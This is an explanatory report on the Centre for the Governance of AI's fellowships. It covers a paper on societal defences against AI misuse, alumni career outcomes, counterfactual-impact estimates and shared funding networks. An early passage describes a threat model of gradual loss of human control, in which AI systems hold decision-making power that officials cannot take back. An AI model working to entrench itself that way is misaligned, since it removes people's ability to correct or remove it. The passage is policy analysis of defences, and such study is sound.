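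None of these measures requires control over the AI model, so they would work equally well if the criminal had downloaded it freely. The category names can mislead about when a measure happens. False documents limit the damage after a theft, but the manufacturer has to plant them beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues class prosecution as avoidance, even though it comes after the crime, because the threat of it deters other criminals.

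They applied the same scheme to election manipulation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a gradual loss of human control to AI decision-makers. Some of the remedies are already in use. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, and hospitals keep backup power in case the grid fails.

The scheme is less convincing for loss of control. In that scenario, companies and governments hand more and more important decisions to AI because it seems to make them better or more cheaply. The proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as they break up monopolies. But officials who had come to depend on those systems might be unable or unwilling to act. Avoidance and defence, such as limits on automation and compulsory human approval of major decisions, therefore matter more here than in the phishing example.

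Bernardi and colleagues meant these examples to suggest possible measures, and did not rank the threats or judge which measures were worth the money. To make those judgments, they proposed a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, compares possible responses, adopts some and measures how well they work. Each step takes time. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood, and AI is changing much faster.

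One way to gain time is for companies to release new models in stages. Another is to give defenders early access to the best AI, so they can find and fix security flaws before attackers have tools of similar quality. This advantage lasts only while widely available models lag behind the best ones, and it helps only organisations that can install the fixes quickly.

The state laws include a few of the paper's recommendations. Illinois, for example, requires the incident reporting and whistleblower protection that Bernardi and colleagues called for. Most of their other measures are the responsibility of employers, election officials, hospitals and power companies, while the state laws impose duties on AI developers.

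## Where did alumni go, and how much did the fellowship matter?

GovAI tells applicants on its page for the 2027 UK fellowship that its alumni have gone on to influential jobs in the American, British and EU governments, at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and at leading think tanks and universities. It gives no numbers, so this could describe most alumni or only a handful.

The page for the Washington fellowship has a longer list, which includes the National Security Council, the Senate and the Heritage Foundation. But that list combines GovAI's "alumni, affiliates, and staff", and GovAI claims only that they have experience working in such places. Jade Leung and Jake Steckler both fit that description. GovAI's *Team* page lists Leung as an affiliate who helped found and lead GovAI, used to work for OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to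 GovAI's *Jake Steckler*, Steckler was a legislative fellow in the Senate before he became a research scholar. Neither career shows that a GovAI fellowship led to a job.

About 60% of alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to GovAI's 2025 annual report. This is the only overall rate GovAI has published. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. The report came out in early 2026, before any of the 2025 fellows had been gone for a year, so the rate must describe earlier and much smaller cohorts. GovAI doesn't say how many people it traced, or whether a job at GovAI itself counts. Its database of alumni careers should allow it to publish fuller figures.

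### What LinkedIn profiles can add

For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an outside analysis, Christopher Clay went through more than 600 LinkedIn profiles by hand, covering current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job. He recorded who had done another fellowship before or after. The figures below compare GovAI with all nine programmes and with ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge.

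| | All nine | GovAI | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 647 | 118 | 84 |
| Did another fellowship | 139 (21.5%) | 24 (20.3%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Did one before | 80 (12.4%) | 15 (12.7%) | 8 (9.5%) |
| Did one after | 72 (11.1%) | 12 (10.2%) | 17 (20.2%) |

Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, because the nine programmes are at roughly the same level. One reader replied that undergraduates also do several internships before they graduate. GovAI's share is close to the average, while ERA sends twice as large a share of its fellows on to further training.

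Only about one in eight GovAI fellows seem to have done another fellowship first. The true share may be higher, because people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles. Clay also counted direct moves in either direction between GovAI and other fellowships, and found 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. These add up to 33, more than the 24 GovAI fellows who had done another fellowship, and he doesn't explain how he counted people who had done several.

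The profiles cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, a group Clay estimated to be a third to a half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, reported 446 alumni, while Clay had found 218. The missing people may have left the field and stopped mentioning MATS, in which case the dataset makes alumni look more committed than they are.

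GovAI's coverage is harder to judge. Its annual reports give a total of 153 seasonal fellows for 2022 to 2025, and 118 profiles would be 77% of that. Either GovAI's fellows are unusually likely to be on LinkedIn, or Clay's count includes earlier fellows or people who held other GovAI posts.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni across the nine programmes still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He calls this a rough indication, and he produced it quickly using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as AI safety. It is consistent with GovAI's 60%, which covers only longer-term jobs in AI governance. A profile gives a person's job title, but not what they do in the job or how they got it.

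### Eight careers

Biographies make it possible to follow some people by name. The table below has five seasonal fellows, followed by three research scholars.

| Person | Time at GovAI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie Bernardi | Winter Fellow, 2024 | Fellow at IAPS |
| Calvin Duff | Winter Fellow, 2026 | Senior Fellow at IAPS, 2026 |
| Michael Bennett | Winter Fellow, 2026 | Research manager at GovAI |
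| Arthur Goemans | Summer Fellow, year unknown | Research fellow at RAND, then due to return to GovAI as a research scholar |
| Lennart Heim | Winter Fellow, then research scholar and staff researcher | RAND, where he also teaches policy analysis |
| Claire Dennis | Research scholar, probably until 2025 | Microsoft, working on AI governance |
| Tom Reed | Research scholar from 2025 | Probably the UK's AI Security Institute |
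| Amelia Michael | Research scholar from 2025 | Center for Technology and Statecraft, working on robotics policy |

The entry for Goemans relies on the Bennett School's *Arthur Goemans*, an undated biography from the University of Cambridge, so he may have changed jobs since it was written. Both he and Heim went to RAND, a large American policy research organisation.

Of the eight, only Dennis is known to have joined an AI company, and only Reed is likely to have joined a government body. Both were also ERA fellows, and ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Reed at the AI Security Institute. He no longer appears among GovAI's staff, which suggests that he left GovAI for the institute. But ERA's list is partly out of date. It still has Dennis at GovAI, although a profile on the same page has her at Microsoft.

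GovAI reports that other alumni of its programmes went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the Senate and the AI Security Institute, but it doesn't name these people. So its claims about companies and governments are harder to check than its claims about think tanks.

Some people stay at GovAI. John Halstead, a former research scholar, took a permanent research post there, then ran the threat modelling team and is now director of research. Matthew van der Merwe and Sophie Williams also moved from one-year posts to longer-term ones.

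Janet Egan and Sihao Huang might be mistaken for alumni, but they don't belong in the table. Egan, Heim's co-author, has no documented GovAI post. She came from the Australian prime minister's department and is now at the Center for a New American Security, according to Just Security. Huang wrote a paper on AI agents with GovAI staff, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sihao Huang* describes him as a doctoral student at Oxford, without mentioning a post at GovAI.

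### Organisations that alumni founded

GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) names two organisations that alumni of its programmes have launched. Trajectory Labs builds safety tests for leading AI companies and simulated tasks that the companies can use to train their models. The Safe AI Forum arranges international talks on AI safety. GovAI doesn't name the founders of either organisation or say whether they were seasonal fellows, research scholars or participants in something else, such as its part-time policy course. The Safe AI Forum has since employed GovAI alumni, as it is among the destinations of the 2025 fellows.

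GovAI now wants to produce more founders. In July 2026 it advertised an entrepreneur-in-residence post, which offers a year's salary and about $150,000 from partner funders to start an organisation or a large project. GovAI takes no stake in what they start, and accepts that some people will decide not to go ahead. These terms are far more generous than a seasonal fellow's, so any organisations that come out of the scheme will be weak evidence of what the three-month programme achieves.

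### Would they have got there anyway?

GovAI chooses its fellows for their promise and rejects more than 99% of applicants. People selected this way would probably do well without the fellowship, so their later jobs are weak evidence that it helped them.

Several fellows already had substantial careers. Duff had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, and Goemans had worked for several EU institutions and the law firm Allen & Overy. Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run its course on AI safety. For people like these, the fellowship may have been a useful introduction to the field or a break between good jobs.

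Bennett's career is better evidence that the fellowship had an effect. According to GovAI's *Michael Bennett* (2026), he was an academic political philosopher for ten years before changing fields. He became a research manager for the fellowship within months of finishing it. That is an unusually direct link between fellowship and job, but the employer was GovAI itself. Bennett had also done a fellowship with another programme, SPAR, in 2025, so he was already moving into AI governance before he joined GovAI's.

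Dennis's case raises the same problem of shared credit. She was at ERA in 2023, before GovAI, and ERA reports that she regards its fellowship as a turning point in her career. ERA and GovAI can both count her job at Microsoft as a success, so adding up the two programmes' results would count it twice. ERA also publishes comments from former fellows, one of whom thinks it "highly likely" that they wouldn't have their current job without the programme. Such comments are some evidence of whether the programme made a difference, but ERA chooses which ones to publish.

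Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be about equally able and keen, so a later difference between them would mostly be due to the fellowship. GovAI could rank its finalists by score and find out what each was doing a year later.

Suppose that 15 of the 25 fellows just above the line (60%) were then working in AI governance, compared with 11 of the 25 people just below it (44%). For every 100 fellows like these, 60 would be working in the field, but the programme would have produced only about 16 of those careers.

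One cohort would be too small to settle the matter. The 95% margin of error on that difference is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 25 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.27

The true effect could therefore lie between −11 and +43 points. Ten cohorts of the same size would cut the margin of error to about 9 points, but GovAI runs only two a year in London, so it would need five years of records. It would also have to persuade rejected applicants to answer its questions.

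Even a large study comparing fellows with rejected applicants would measure only what GovAI adds over the next best option, since rejected applicants can join ERA, IAPS or Pivotal instead. Its results also wouldn't apply to the strongest candidates, who may need the fellowship least. And if an alumnus gets a government job ahead of an equally good candidate, the fellowship has changed the alumnus's career without giving the government any more expertise.

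Clay left open the question of how fellowships affect careers. He called this effect the "golden egg" of his project, said that several people who run fellowships wanted to know it, and asked readers for ideas on how to measure it.

### Shared funders and a small network

If the fellowship does change careers, it matters who pays for it and whose views it spreads. GovAI's funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many donors on giving platforms. GovAI spent $11.9 million that year. Its annual report doesn't list any AI company as a funder or give the amount each funder contributed.

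The worry is that a few donors support much of the field, and that the same people move between think tanks, AI companies and government. Fellows who hope to work for one of these organisations may avoid upsetting the others. For example, four of GovAI's listed affiliates work at Google DeepMind, including GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. Another, Michael Aird, directs the AI programme at Longview, one of GovAI's funders.

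Selection could narrow the range of views further. GovAI looks for people with a serious interest in a career in AI governance. That is reasonable for a training programme, but it will put off people who think the field exaggerates the risks. Former fellows can also help choose their successors. Bennett, for example, is now a research manager, and GovAI's research managers share responsibility for selection.

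Published criticism of such networks has mostly concerned other organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is about influence on the White House, so its criticism applies to GovAI's fellowships only by analogy. It discusses Ben Buchanan, an adviser to President Biden who helped restrict chip exports to China, and notes that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

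The usual reply is that governments need the expertise, wherever it comes from. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, writes in the annual report that expertise is scarce in key institutions, especially government bodies. GovAI has lent staff to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Egan and Heim made a similar point when they proposed checks on cloud customers. A new regulator would know much less than the companies it supervised, so they wanted it to bring in outside experts, including AI researchers, to keep the industry from capturing it. On that view, a government without its own specialists would depend even more on the companies.

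Some of GovAI's work also suggests that its connections don't stop it from criticising AI companies. In 2025, its researchers advised companies on safety policies while criticising AI companies' policies of relaxing safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model. GovAI promises to bring together fellows of different political backgrounds in Washington, but it doesn't publish figures on how well it does this.

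The shortage of experts is a good reason to train more of them, but a weaker reason to train them all within the same network. One project GovAI suggests to its entrepreneurs is an organisation to place AI experts in governments outside the United States. It would help with the shortage, but its founder would start with GovAI's contacts and money from GovAI's partner funders.
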